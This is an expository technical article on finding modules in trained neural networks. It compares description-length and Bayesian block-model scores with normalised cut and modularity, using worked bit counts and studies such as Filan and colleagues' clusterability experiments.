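# Description length and Bayesian scores as tests for modules in trained neural networks

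## Modules, circuits and the idea of a shortest description

Module detection is the attempt to divide a trained neural network into parts that do separate jobs. Engineers design how a network learns but don't specify what it learns, so they don't know in advance what its parts will be. Anyone who wants to study, edit or check the network piece by piece needs a rule for choosing the pieces. One family of rules, from information theory, is to choose the division that allows the shortest complete description of the network. Bayesian statistics leads to nearly the same rule, which is to choose the division that is most probable given the network.

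### Units, weights and circuits

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations change from input to input. The network forms a graph, with units as nodes and weights as edges. Language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer, whose attention heads move information between positions in a text, but a transformer is still a graph of components passing numbers forward.

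A module is a group of units, directions or weights that does one job largely independently of the rest of the network. A circuit is the subgraph of the computation responsible for one specified behaviour. In a small example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, a two-layer transformer reads the sequence A B C A B and predicts C. One attention head copies information about each symbol onto the next position, so the position holding C also carries information about the B before it. A later head uses this information to attend from the final B to the position holding C. The two heads and the connection between them are the circuit for this behaviour.

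Another behaviour could also use one of the two heads in that account, so circuits can overlap. Identifying a circuit also requires someone to name a behaviour first and choose what counts as a node. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) leaves the choice of node to the user, who can pick single neurons, whole heads or image filters. A search for modules starts without a named behaviour and usually covers the whole network. It often seeks a partition, which assigns every unit to exactly one group, so its groups cannot share units.

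A network does not necessarily have modules. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) assume that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms equally on every input. They point out that if it did, there would be no separable parts to find.

### Dense wiring and separate jobs

A network is structurally modular if its connections are dense within groups of units and sparse between them. It is functionally modular if one group can do its work, or lose the ability to, without much effect on the work of another. Wiring is much easier to measure than function, which makes it tempting to infer functional modularity from structural modularity.

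Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built a network to test that inference. It has two halves of 25 units, each densely wired inside, and each half sees its own handwritten digit. The network must return one digit if both are odd or both even, and the other digit if they differ. Each half could therefore read its own digit and send across a single bit, odd or even. The experimenters varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the halves that actually exist. For this design the standard measure of structural modularity, Q, which compares the share of connections inside groups with the share expected under random wiring, works out as

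Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p),

with a maximum of 1/2. Three different measures of specialisation agreed that even above Q = 0.4 the halves were only weakly specialised. That value corresponds to about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction, and 69 connections can carry a great deal more than one bit. In an earlier version with 100 units per half, Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, found that two of their three measures began to rise only above Q = 0.49, when fewer than about one in a hundred of the possible cross-connections remained. This is a toy network with a purpose-built task. It is enough to refute the inference from wiring to jobs as a general rule, but it gives no idea how often the inference fails in large trained networks.

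A network can also keep jobs separate when they share units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on eleven cognitive tasks and picked two with no computation in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two overlapping stimuli. They then looked for a double dissociation, in which removing one part of the network's activity harms only the first task and removing another part harms only the second. In networks with the smooth tanh nonlinearity, their dissociation index was 0.00 when the parts were sets of units, and 0.08 after a search for a better assignment of units. It rose to 0.37 when they allowed a rotation, so that each part was a set of directions (fixed weighted combinations of units), and to 0.47 with a more general linear map.

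The networks therefore separated the two tasks, but along directions that span multiple units. The numbers need cautious interpretation because Saha and colleagues used the two known tasks to fit their maps, and a criterion without that information might miss the same directions. Still, any method that sorts whole neurons into groups would have found almost nothing in these networks, however good its score.

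### Superposition and ablation

Superposition, in which a layer uses overlapping directions to represent more features than it has neurons, also makes neuron-by-neuron sorting difficult. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case. One unit carries two yes-or-no features, f₁ and f₂, by taking the value h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) gives the first feature and ReLU(−h) gives the second. Both readings are correct unless both features are present, in which case h is zero and both look absent. If each feature occurs independently on 5% of inputs, this mistake happens on one input in 400. The nonlinearity is essential because the best linear readout accounts for only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are.

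Such a unit does two jobs at once, but a partition has to assign it to one module. A unit can also respond to several unrelated features without superposition. If two features each sit on their own unit and the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both units respond to both features, but the two feature directions are still at right angles, and rotating back puts each feature on its own unit again. Barez and colleagues accordingly treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis rather than an established fact.

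Ablation means removing or replacing part of a network and measuring how its output changes. Suppose a network has two hidden units, u and v, with one output equal to u and another equal to v. Setting u to zero makes the first output wrong but leaves the second unchanged, which is good evidence that the units have separate functions. The size of the effect depends on the replacement value. If u averages 5, setting it to zero lowers the first output by 5 on average, whereas setting it to 5 removes only the variation between inputs. Ablation can also miss a unit's function when another unit duplicates it. If a third unit w duplicates u and the first output is the larger of the two, deleting u alone changes nothing.

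A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if deleting it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when experimenters hold the rest of the network at reference values. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

### Two-part codes and their Bayesian reading

Description length is the number of bits needed to state a model and then the data given that model. Minimum description length (MDL) is the rule of choosing the model for which that number is smallest. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, bases the rule on the observation that any regularity in data can be used to compress them. The simplest version is a two-part code,

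L(M) + L(D|M),

where L(M) is the number of bits that state the model M, and L(D|M) the number that state the data D to somebody who already knows M.

A record of 10,000 coin tosses, 2,000 of them heads, takes 10,000 bits at one bit per toss. A code designed for a coin that lands heads one time in five uses 2.32 bits for each head and 0.32 for each tail, or 7,219 bits in all. The receiver also needs to know the bias. Specifying it as one of 10,001 evenly spaced values takes another 13.3 bits, for a total of about 7,233.

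Suppose the coin may have been swapped halfway through. Stating two biases takes 26.6 bits instead of 13.3. If both halves contain 20% heads, the second bias doesn't shorten the rest of the message, so the total is 13 bits longer. If the first half has 10% heads and the second 30%, the total drops to about 6,778 bits, even with the second bias included. The same arithmetic applies to dividing a network into modules. Each additional group takes bits to specify, and is justified only when it shortens the rest of the message by more.

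The link with probability comes from a budget that all codes must respect. In a code where no codeword is the beginning of another, the quantities 2^(−L), added up over everything the code can express, total at most 1. They therefore behave like probabilities. In the other direction, any probability P yields a code length of −log₂ P, apart from rounding to whole bits. Applied to both parts of the message, this gives

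L(M) + L(D|M) = −log₂ P(M) − log₂ P(D|M) = −log₂ [P(M) × P(D|M)].

P(M) is the prior, the probability given to the model before seeing the data, and P(D|M) is the likelihood. By Bayes' rule, their product is proportional to the probability of the model given the data, so the model that gives the shortest description is also the most probable one. The flat grid in the coin example is a prior that gives every bias a probability of 1 in 10,001. Peixoto (2021), in *Inferring, explaining, and compressing*, uses the same identity for graphs, where the most probable division into groups is also the one that compresses the graph most.

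A Bayesian can also average the probability of the tosses over all possible biases instead of choosing one. This average is the marginal likelihood, or evidence. With a flat prior, it corresponds to 7,226 bits here, about 7 fewer than the two-part code, which is longer because it reserves a different message for the same tosses under every possible bias.

The equivalence holds only for proper codes. Subtracting a convenient penalty for each module punishes complexity, but that alone does not make a formula a description length. Peixoto shows that any clustering score can be rewritten as inference under some implicit model and prior, but the implied code is not guaranteed to compress anything. Even with a proper code, L(M) is a weakness because, as Grünwald warns, the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another. He also warns that anyone who has already seen the data can design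 a code that describes the data in a single bit, so the code has to be chosen before seeing the data.

### What the code compresses

Most of the differences between the methods in this field result from the choice of what to treat as the data, which is obvious with coins but not with a trained network.

The data to be compressed can be the graph of weights. Peixoto describes a sender who transmits the group of every node, then the number of edges between each pair of groups, then the remaining details of the wiring. The usual model is the stochastic block model, in which the chance of an edge depends only on the groups of the two nodes it connects. The data can also be the activations recorded over many inputs, which compress well when some units' activations can be predicted from others'. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) instead describes the weights that the network uses on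 each input. It splits the full set of weights into parameter components, which are vectors that add up to the original weights, so that a few of them suffice for each input. One motive is that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but needlessly long.

Finally, the data can be the network's computation. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, count the bits in an explanation of a network plus the bits needed to correct the explanation until it matches the network. Because the network is fully known and contains no noise, they fix a tolerated mismatch and look for the least complex explanation within it, rather than simply minimising the sum. They also accept that complexity depends on the interpreter's goals and prior knowledge, which makes the computation the most relevant target and the hardest to measure.

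A good code for a network's graph can be a poor code for its weights or activations. A ReLU unit that never fires may have thousands of incoming weights. A code for the graph must include them all, while a code for the weights in use can leave them out. If horses mostly appear on green fields, a horse detector and a green detector will fire together, and a code for activations saves bits by grouping them even if no weight connects them. Bushnaq and colleagues, whose method belongs to the parameter family, ask which description should be short and treat the parameters used per input as a proxy for what they want to compress.

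All of these differ from the more familiar use of MDL in training, where the network is the model and the training set is the data. That score favours small networks and has no term for how a network divides into parts.

### Bad scores and bad searches

A method can return the wrong modules either because the right structure does not have the best score, which is a score failure, or because it does but the algorithm never finds it, which is a search failure.

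In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) separated failures of the score from failures of the search by starting the search at a known solution. They studied training rather than modules, but the same design can be applied to modules. They took small recurrent networks known to solve, or very nearly solve, formal-language tasks and modified them under different scores with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the best-scoring networks. One task requires a run of a's followed by equally many b's, and the perfect network for it takes 139 bits to describe. Under minimum description length (MDL), the search ended with a network of the same size and almost the same performance. Under L2, a standard penalty on squared weights, it ended with a 600-bit network whose test loss was 11% above the optimum.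 Since the search started at the perfect solution and left it for a network with a better L2 score, the failure came from the score rather than the search.

An earlier attempt to train networks with MDL failed on a language with two kinds of nested bracket, and Abudy and colleagues attributed the failure to the limits of the search. Their own run on that language is more of a problem for MDL. It started from a perfect network of 579 bits and ended with one of 327 bits whose test loss was 2% above the optimum. The smaller network reduces L(M) by 252 bits and adds only about 9 to L(D|M), so the slightly wrong network has the shorter description on that training sample. If the increase in L(D|M) grew in proportion to the data, the sample would have to be nearly thirty times larger before the original network had the shorter description.

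The same comparison works for modules when the tester has built them into the network. The tester computes the description length of the planted partition and of the partition that the search returned. If the planted partition has the shorter description, the search failed. If the returned partition is wrong but has the shorter description, the score failed, and a better search would not help. An ordinary trained network has no planted partition to compare with, and it has too many possible partitions to try them all. Ten units allow 115,975 partitions, and a hundred units allow more than 10^115.

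## Scoring groups of neurons with block models

A stochastic block model can score a proposed set of modules by comparing the lengths of two messages that describe the same graph. One message begins with the groups and the number of edges between each pair of groups, while the other uses no groups. The grouping is justified if its message is shorter.

### Counting the bits

As an example, consider two layers of 8 units, with a weight between every unit in the first layer and every unit in the second. The first step turns these 64 weights into a graph, most simply by drawing an edge wherever a weight's absolute value exceeds a threshold. In this example, 28 edges remain. The receiver already knows which layer each unit is in, so the message only has to specify which of the 64 positions hold an edge.

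Without groups, the sender states the number of edges, which could be anything from 0 to 64, and then picks out the actual arrangement from all the arrangements with that many edges:

log₂ 65 + log₂ C(64, 28) = 6.0 + 60.0 = 66.0 bits.

Here C(64, 28) is the number of ways to choose 28 positions out of 64.

Now divide each layer into two groups of 4. The sender spends one bit per unit on its group, or 16 bits in all. The groups cut the 64 positions into four blocks of 16. Stating how many edges a block holds, from 0 to 16, takes log₂ 17 = 4.09 bits, or 16.3 for all four. The last part of the message gives the positions inside each block. If the blocks hold 13, 13, 1 and 1 edges, this takes

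2 log₂ C(16, 13) + 2 log₂ C(16, 1) = 18.3 + 8.0 = 26.3 bits.

The total is 58.6 bits, so the split saves 7.4 bits and is the better model under MDL. Distributing the same 28 edges differently among the blocks can change which model is better.

| Edges in the four blocks | Partition | Counts | Positions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0 | 6.0 | 60.0 | 66.0 |
| 13, 13, 1, 1 | 16 | 16.3 | 26.3 | 58.6 |
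| 12, 12, 2, 2 | 16 | 16.3 | 35.5 | 67.8 |
| 10, 10, 4, 4 | 16 | 16.3 | 47.6 | 79.9 |

With counts of 10, 10, 4 and 4, two of the blocks are two and a half times as dense as the others, but MDL still rejects the split by 14 bits. It also rejects the split, narrowly, when the counts are 12, 12, 2 and 2. Encoding the groups and counts takes 32.3 bits wherever the edges are, which is a lot to save on only 64 positions. Larger layers make this easier because the number of positions grows with the square of the number of units. In two layers of 32 units with the same densities as the first example, dividing each layer in half saves about 34 bits.

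### The general formula and its Bayesian meaning

Peixoto (2017), in *Bayesian stochastic blockmodeling*, gives the general version. Write A for the graph, b for the list of group memberships and e for the table of edge counts between groups. The description length is

Σ = −log₂ P(A|e, b) − log₂ P(e, b).

The second term is the price of the model and the first is the price of the edges once the receiver has the model. Peixoto calls this form microcanonical, a term from statistical physics, because the graph must match the counts exactly and not just on average. For a graph with no repeated edges and no edges from a node to itself,

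P(A|e, b) = ∏(r<s) eᵣₛ! × ∏(r) eᵣᵣ!! ÷ ∏(r) nᵣ^(eᵣ).

Group r has nᵣ nodes and eᵣ edge ends, eᵣₛ edges run between groups r and s, and eᵣᵣ is twice the number of edges inside r. The double factorial multiplies every second number, so 6!! is 6 × 4 × 2. The model places each edge end on a random node of its group, which gives the denominator, and the numerator counts the orders in which the same edges could have been placed. Two edges may join the same pair of nodes, which is rare in a sparse graph. In a graph as dense as the 8-by-8 example, allowing repeated edges would lengthen the code for the positions in the accepted split from 26.3 to 46.9 bits, so the example used a code with at most one edge per position.

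Since P(A|b) × P(b) = 2^(−Σ), Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of a partition as

P(b|A) = 2^(−Σ) / P(A).

P(A) is the same for every partition, so the partition with the shortest description is again the most probable one. Computing P(A|b) normally requires averaging over the unknown edge densities. The microcanonical form avoids this because a given graph and partition fit only one table of counts. In the example, stating a count and then an arrangement gives exactly the same description length as averaging over all edge probabilities from 0 to 1 with a flat prior. The same identity gives the 7,226 bits for the marginal likelihood in the earlier coin example.

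If the two models are equally probable beforehand, a partition whose description is d bits shorter is therefore 2^d times as probable. The 7.4 bits in the example correspond to odds of about 165 to 1 for the split, and the 14 bits to about 16,000 to 1 against it.

Counting the bits needed to describe the model limits the number of groups. *Quantifying metadata relevance to network block structure using description length* (2023) points out that the likelihood alone is highest when every node has its own block. With those bits included, Peixoto found ten groups in a network of American college football teams, closely matching the conferences in which the teams play, and only one group after rewiring the games at random. Using one bit per unit, as in the example, is the simplest way to encode the groups, but it in effect assumes that they are about equal in size. *Nonparametric Bayesian inference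 of the microcanonical stochastic block model* (Peixoto, 2016) therefore replaces it with a prior that first draws the number of groups and their sizes.

### Hofman and Wiggins's two densities

The use of a code to choose the number of modules predates these formulas. *An information-theoretic framework for resolving community structure in complex networks* used a two-part code and found that a network of scientific journals had its shortest description with four modules. Hofman and Wiggins (2007), in *A Bayesian Approach to Network Modularity*, used a Bayesian score instead. Their model has only two edge probabilities, one for pairs of nodes in the same module and one for pairs in different modules. They choose the number of modules K with the highest evidence P(A|K), which is averaged over the two probabilities, the module sizes and all assignments of nodes to modules.

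With N nodes and K modules there are K^N assignments, too many to add up, so Hofman and Wiggins replace the exact sum with a bound. They approximate the posterior by giving each node its own table of module probabilities, then update these tables and the estimated densities in turn until the bound stops improving. The user sets only a maximum number of modules, and any extra modules end up empty. On rings of four-node cliques (groups in which every pair of nodes has an edge), the method found the right number of modules throughout the tested range, while maximising modularity Q began to merge neighbouring cliques when the ring had 15 of them. On the 2000 football schedule, the method found twelve modules and placed 105 of 115 teams in their own conference.

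Using fewer densities can save bits. If a module in the 8-by-8 example consists of one group from each layer, the sender needs two counts instead of four, and the 13, 13, 1, 1 split drops from 58.6 to 54.8 bits. The 12, 12, 2, 2 split drops to 64.5 bits, which is below 66.0, so the simpler model accepts a division that the general one rejects. The saving depends on the modules having the same density, which isn't guaranteed in a trained network. *Statistical inference of assortative community structures* (2020) develops a later, related model that also works without knowing the number of groups.

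### Degrees, nested groups and weights

A plain block model treats the nodes of a group as interchangeable, which implies they have about the same degree, or number of edges. When degrees vary widely, the model tends to sort nodes by degree. Peixoto illustrates this with a network of political blogs. When limited to two groups, the plain model separates heavily linked blogs from lightly linked ones, regardless of their politics. The degree-corrected model gives each node its own tendency to attract edges, and it separates the blogs into the two political camps.

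The degree-corrected model requires the sender to transmit every node's degree as well, so the correction is justified only if the total description is still shorter. For the blogs, it is shorter when the number of groups is left free. The plain model needs 89,938 bits and uses 42 groups, the degree-corrected model needs 87,162 bits and uses 23, and a version with a prior better suited to uneven degrees needs 84,890 bits and uses 20.

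At least one trained network has degrees uneven enough to warrant degree correction. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), which introduces a language-model architecture, reports a graph of 8,192 neurons with 46,820 edges left after thresholding. Its degree distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few neurons have far more connections than most. A plain block model would probably use many of its groups to separate those hubs from the rest.

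The table of edge counts causes a different problem, because it grows with the square of the number of groups. Peixoto shows the effect on 64 separate cliques of ten nodes each. The shortest description puts them into 32 groups of two cliques, even though the 64 cliques are easy to see in the graph. By his formulas, going from 32 groups to 64 saves about 3,000 bits on the edges. But it adds about 2,750 bits to the table, which grows from 528 entries to 2,080, and nearly 700 bits to the partition. Peixoto (2012) had already derived the general limit in *Parsimonious module inference in large networks*. For a fixed average degree, the number of groups that this kind of code can find grows only with the square root of the number of nodes.

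The nested model shortens the description of the table by treating the table as a graph. The groups become nodes, a second block model sorts them into larger groups, and this repeats until one group remains. The nested model recovers all 64 cliques with a shorter total description. *Community detection in networks* (2016), a review, reports that the smallest detectable group grows with the square root of the number of nodes in the flat model, but only with the logarithm of that number in the nested one. This matters for neural networks because a layer can have thousands of units, and a module of ten would be far too small for the flat model to detect.

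Peixoto also describes a version in which a node can belong to several groups. This seems a natural choice for neurons that take part in several jobs, but every extra membership adds bits to the description. A model without overlap can represent the same graph by using a separate group for each combination of memberships. In his comparisons, the model without overlap gave the shorter description for most networks, especially larger ones. None of this evidence comes from artificial neural networks, and a code for edges cannot recover directions that span many units.

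Thresholding discards information before the scoring begins. If the weights between groups come in three typical sizes, any single threshold lumps two of the sizes together. Aicher, Jacobs and Clauset (2013), in *Adapting the Stochastic Block Model to Edge-Weighted Networks*, found that a model of the weights themselves outperformed the usual threshold followed by a plain block model. Peixoto (2017), in *Nonparametric weighted stochastic block models*, writes the score as

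P(A, x|b) = P(A|b) × P(x|A, b),

where x stands for the weights on the existing edges. Weights between the same two groups come from one distribution, and the method averages over that distribution's parameters.

In a fully connected layer every possible edge exists, so only the second factor contains information about groups. Peixoto analyses a graph with the same property, the voting correlations between every pair of 475 members of Brazil's lower house. The model separates government from opposition and finds many smaller groups inside them. When he shuffles the correlations at random among the pairs, the model finds a single group. Shuffling the weights within a trained layer would be a similar control, showing whether the groups come from the arrangement of the weights or only from their sizes.

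### Searching by merges and random moves

Finding the best partition exactly is generally infeasible. The search that Peixoto describes starts with many small groups and merges them, choosing the merges that lengthen the description least. Between merges, it moves single nodes from one group to another. It repeats this process for different numbers of groups to find a good starting point.

A Monte Carlo stage then refines the result. It proposes moving one node to another group and computes the change in Σ, which only involves the edges at that node. If a move and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed, the algorithm always accepts a move that shortens the description, and accepts one that lengthens it by 3 bits with probability 2^(−3), or 1/8. If they are not equally likely, the rule includes a correction factor. Accepting some moves that lengthen the description lets the search leave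 a partition that no single move can improve. If it runs long enough, the procedure visits partitions in proportion to their posterior probability. Gradually penalising these longer descriptions more heavily turns it into a search for the minimum.

In a large graph, proposals to move a node to a randomly chosen group would nearly always fail. Peixoto's algorithm instead picks a random neighbour of the node, looks up that neighbour's group, and proposes moving the node to a group that shares many edges with the neighbour's group. The algorithm doesn't assume that neighbours are in the same group, so it works for layered networks, where a unit's neighbours are never in its own layer. One pass over all the nodes takes time proportional to the number of edges, regardless of the number of groups, and Peixoto reports using the algorithm successfully on graphs with 10⁷ to 10⁸ edges. A single dense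 matrix between two layers of 8,192 units is within that range, with 67 million weights, but a whole large language model is not.

### Block models on trained networks

Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, applied a probabilistic group model to trained networks. They trained with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero, then drew an edge wherever the absolute weight reached a threshold ξ. Most community-detection methods look for groups with many internal edges, but units in the same layer of these networks have no edges between them. Watanabe and colleagues therefore took one layer at a time and grouped units that connect to similar units in the adjacent layers.

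Their model gives each community c a share π(c) of the layer's units and two lists of probabilities: τ(c, i), that an incoming edge comes from unit i of the layer before, and τ′(c, j), that an outgoing edge goes to unit j of the layer after. Expectation-maximisation fits the model by alternating two steps. Given the current probabilities, it computes how likely each unit is to belong to each community, in proportion to

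π(c) × ∏ τ(c, i) × ∏ τ′(c, j),

with the products taken over the unit's incoming and outgoing edges. Given those memberships, it re-estimates the shares and probabilities. Watanabe and colleagues ran this from ten random starts per layer and kept the result with the highest expected log-likelihood.

To test the method, they generated data from three independent networks with 15 units per layer, trained one new network with 45 units per layer on the combined data, and recovered the three parts. They then added random bundles of connections between the three source networks. The method separated the units almost correctly with up to seven bundles and began to fail at eight. They also trained 300 networks at each of several settings and compared each network's modularity with its error on new data. On the synthetic data, more modular networks tended to have lower error, with correlations as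 strong as −0.72, but this correlation disappeared when the inputs depended strongly on one another. On data about Japanese municipalities, the correlation was −0.03.

The planted test is encouraging but easy, because the source networks were joined by only a few added connections or none. A larger problem is that the method does not penalise extra communities. In a layer with 45 units on each side, each extra community adds 89 free parameters, so users cannot rely on the likelihood to decide when to stop adding them. Hofman and Wiggins had already made this objection to fitting block models by expectation-maximisation. Watanabe and colleagues wrote that evaluating their communities would need a statistical test or a model-selection method, and that network analysis had not yet produced one. But Hofman and Wiggins's method was by then ten years old, and Peixoto's first MDL score for block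 models was about five.

Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, changed the model to distinguish positive from negative weights and to allow units without connections. In a separate step, they measured what each community does. They measured an input's effect on a community by replacing that input with its average and recording how much the community's activations changed. They measured a community's effect on an output by replacing the activations of all the community's units with their averages and recording the change in that output.

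On synthetic data with three planted networks, each community responded to the right inputs and affected the right outputs. On a network that classifies simple drawings, several communities in the same layer had similar inputs and effects, and Watanabe and colleagues suggested that fewer communities might describe the network better. They left choosing the number of communities to future work.

No published study appears to have fitted a full description-length block model, which includes the bits needed to describe the partition and the counts, to a trained artificial network. Later work on neuron graphs mostly uses clustering without computing a description length. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) compares the clustering of trained weights with that of shuffled weights. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) applies the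 Leiden community-detection algorithm to a graph of neurons that matter on the same prompts, then checks the groups by ablation. Bushnaq and colleagues use description length on language models, but for pieces of weight matrices. The case for block models on neurons is therefore based on their results with other kinds of graph and on small tests of simpler, related models.

### Wiring and function

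A shorter description with groups is evidence that the edges have structure beyond what the one-group code already includes, but that structure may be trivial. Suppose the receiver in the 8-by-8 example did not know the layers, so that an edge could join any two of the 16 units. One group would then take 97.4 bits, while using the two layers as groups would take 91.7. The shorter description would be evidence of real structure, but only of the network's division into layers. Similarly, in the trained drawing classifier of Watanabe and colleagues, one input community consisted of pixels around the edge of the image that the network hardly used for any output.

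Splitting a network into groups can save many bits even when the groups differ little in what they do. At a modularity of 0.4, the halves of Béna and Goodman's two-part network were only weakly specialised, yet splitting the graph into those halves saves more than 1,700 bits, enough to favour the split beyond reasonable doubt.

The graph of weights also leaves out things that determine function. Each unit normally adds a constant, its bias, to its weighted sum. Making the biases of a group of ReLU units very negative stops the units from ever firing, so the group does nothing, but the weights and the description stay the same. Networks that compute the same function can also have different graphs and scores. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but it can push incoming weights over the threshold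 and outgoing weights below it.

Description length can still help connect wiring with function if the functional labels come from elsewhere. *Quantifying metadata relevance to network block structure using description length* uses it to test whether known node labels are related to a graph's block structure. An experimenter could label each unit by the output that degrades most when the unit is removed, then use those labels as the partition. In the 8-by-8 example, where having no groups gives 66.0 bits, labels that matched the two groups would give 58.6, and labels that left seven edges in each block would give 86.3. The removals would provide the evidence about function, and the description length would show whether the wiring divides the units in the same way.

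## Clustering the graph of neurons without a code

Most searches for modules in trained networks use a measure of how strongly groups connect internally, usually normalised cut or modularity Q, instead of a description length. They look for the partition with the best value. Both measures are simpler than a code, but neither includes the bits needed to state the partition, so a good value needs some other comparison before it counts as evidence of modules.

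### Normalised cut and spectral clustering

Let the edge between two units have a weight equal to the absolute value of the network's weight between them. A unit's degree is the sum of its edge weights, and the volume of a group, vol(X), is the sum of its units' degrees. For a partition into groups X₁ to Xₖ, the normalised cut is

n-cut = Σ(r) W(Xᵣ, rest) ÷ vol(Xᵣ),

where W(Xᵣ, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave group r. Each term is the share of a group's weight that leads outside it, so n-cut divided by k is the average share over the k groups. Without the division by volume, the best cut would often just split off one weakly connected unit.

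In the earlier example, two layers of 8 units have 13, 13, 1 and 1 edges in their four blocks. If each module consists of one group from each layer, it has 28 edge ends, 2 of them on edges that leave the module, so the n-cut is 2/28 + 2/28 = 0.14. The n-cut rises to 0.57 when the blocks hold 10, 10, 4 and 4 edges, and to 1 when each holds 7.

Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is infeasible for large graphs. Spectral clustering solves an easier, continuous version of the problem in four steps:

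1. Put the edge weights in a matrix A and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D, and form the Laplacian L = D − A.
2. Compute the k eigenvectors of D⁻¹L with the smallest eigenvalues.
3. Give each unit k coordinates, which are its entries in those eigenvectors.
4. Group the resulting points with k-means, which alternates between assigning each point to the nearest of k centres and moving each centre to the average of its points.

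If the graph had k disconnected parts, all the units in each part would have the same coordinates, and the last step would be trivial. Weak connections between the parts spread these coordinates out a little. The user has to choose k, because n-cut tends to rise with the number of groups and is zero when there is only one.

### Modularity and the Louvain method

In the notation of the block models, with E edges in total, modularity is

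Q = Σ(r) [eᵣᵣ/2E − (eᵣ/2E)²].

The two terms are the actual share of edges inside group r and the share expected under random wiring. In the example, Q is 26/28 − 1/2 = 0.43. If the groups have equal volumes, Q equals 1 − n-cut/k − 1/k, so for a fixed k the two measures rank such partitions identically. The last term makes Q comparable across partitions with different numbers of groups.

The Louvain method searches for a partition with high Q, starting with every node in its own community. It visits the nodes in turn and moves each one to the neighbouring community that raises Q most. Adding a node of degree kᵢ to a community of volume K raises Q if the weight of the node's edges to that community exceeds kᵢK/2E, the amount expected by chance. When no move raises Q, the method collapses each community into a single node and repeats the process on the smaller graph. The result can depend on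 the order of visits, so different random seeds can give different partitions.

A positive Q is weak evidence of modules. The 10, 10, 4, 4 split has a Q of 0.21, although it fails the description-length test by 14 bits. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo show in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* that random graphs can have high modularity, because a search over partitions picks out chance variations in where the edges fall. *Comparing community structure identification* gives an example with a Q of 0.208, a random network of 128 nodes and 1,024 links.

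*Community detection in graphs* (2009), a review, therefore treats a maximum Q as significant only if it is appreciably higher than the maximum for randomly rewired versions of the same graph. The maximum for rewired graphs rises as the average degree falls, so pruning a network (deleting its smallest weights) could raise Q without creating modules. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (2009) adds that the maximum depends on the number of nodes and modules, and advises against comparing Q across networks.

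### Trained networks against shuffled ones

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) compared trained image classifiers with randomly initialized networks of the same design and with copies of the trained networks whose weights were shuffled within each layer. They divided each network into 12 clusters by spectral clustering and measured the n-cut. If all units were equally connected and the clusters were equal in size, 11/12 of each cluster's connection weight would go to other clusters, giving an n-cut of 11.

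One group of networks had four hidden layers of 256 units and classified handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or pictures of clothing. Another group was convolutional, with each image filter treated as a unit, and included six published networks trained on the large ImageNet collection. Some networks had 90% of their weights pruned, and some used dropout, which switches off random units during training. The table shows some of the results, and its last column is each n-cut divided by 12.

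| Network | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Weight leaving clusters, trained / shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unpruned | 10.02 | 10.17 | 84% / 85% |
| MNIST, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74% / 77% |
| MNIST, pruned, dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% / 77% |
| MNIST, pruned, L1 penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 84% / 23% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 87% / 84% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, pruned, dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 53% / 66% |
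| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 66% / 71% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34% / 35% |

In the first three rows, all five networks trained under each setting had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their own shuffles. The ImageNet networks did about as well against 100 shuffles each. The differences are statistically strong but mostly small. ResNet-50's n-cut is dozens of standard deviations below those of its shuffles, but only 1.4% lower.

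Pruned small convolutional networks, however, were less clusterable than their shuffles. Networks trained with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, were far less clusterable than theirs. Their shuffles probably contained small groups of neurons with almost no connections to the rest, which lower the n-cut without being useful modules. Filan and colleagues found such groups in some networks trained with an L2 penalty, and retrained those networks until the n-cut was well above zero.

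In further experiments, networks trained on random images with random labels failed to learn them and were no more clusterable than their shuffles. When the random dataset was small enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout were more clusterable than their shuffles, by 8.75 to 9.15 on average. Clusterability therefore accompanies learning and doesn't arise automatically from the training algorithm. But random labels have no obvious subtasks, so finding clusters in networks that memorised them weakens the idea that clusters correspond to separate jobs.

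A second experiment supports that idea more. Each image contained two digits side by side, and the network had to output the last digit of their sum. After pruning, the n-cut was 8.46, against 9.18 for the shuffles. In a control task, where both digits were the same and the network only had to name that digit, it was 8.92 against 9.04. The task that rewards separate processing produced more clustering relative to the shuffles than the control did, although n-cut alone cannot show whether each cluster handled one digit.

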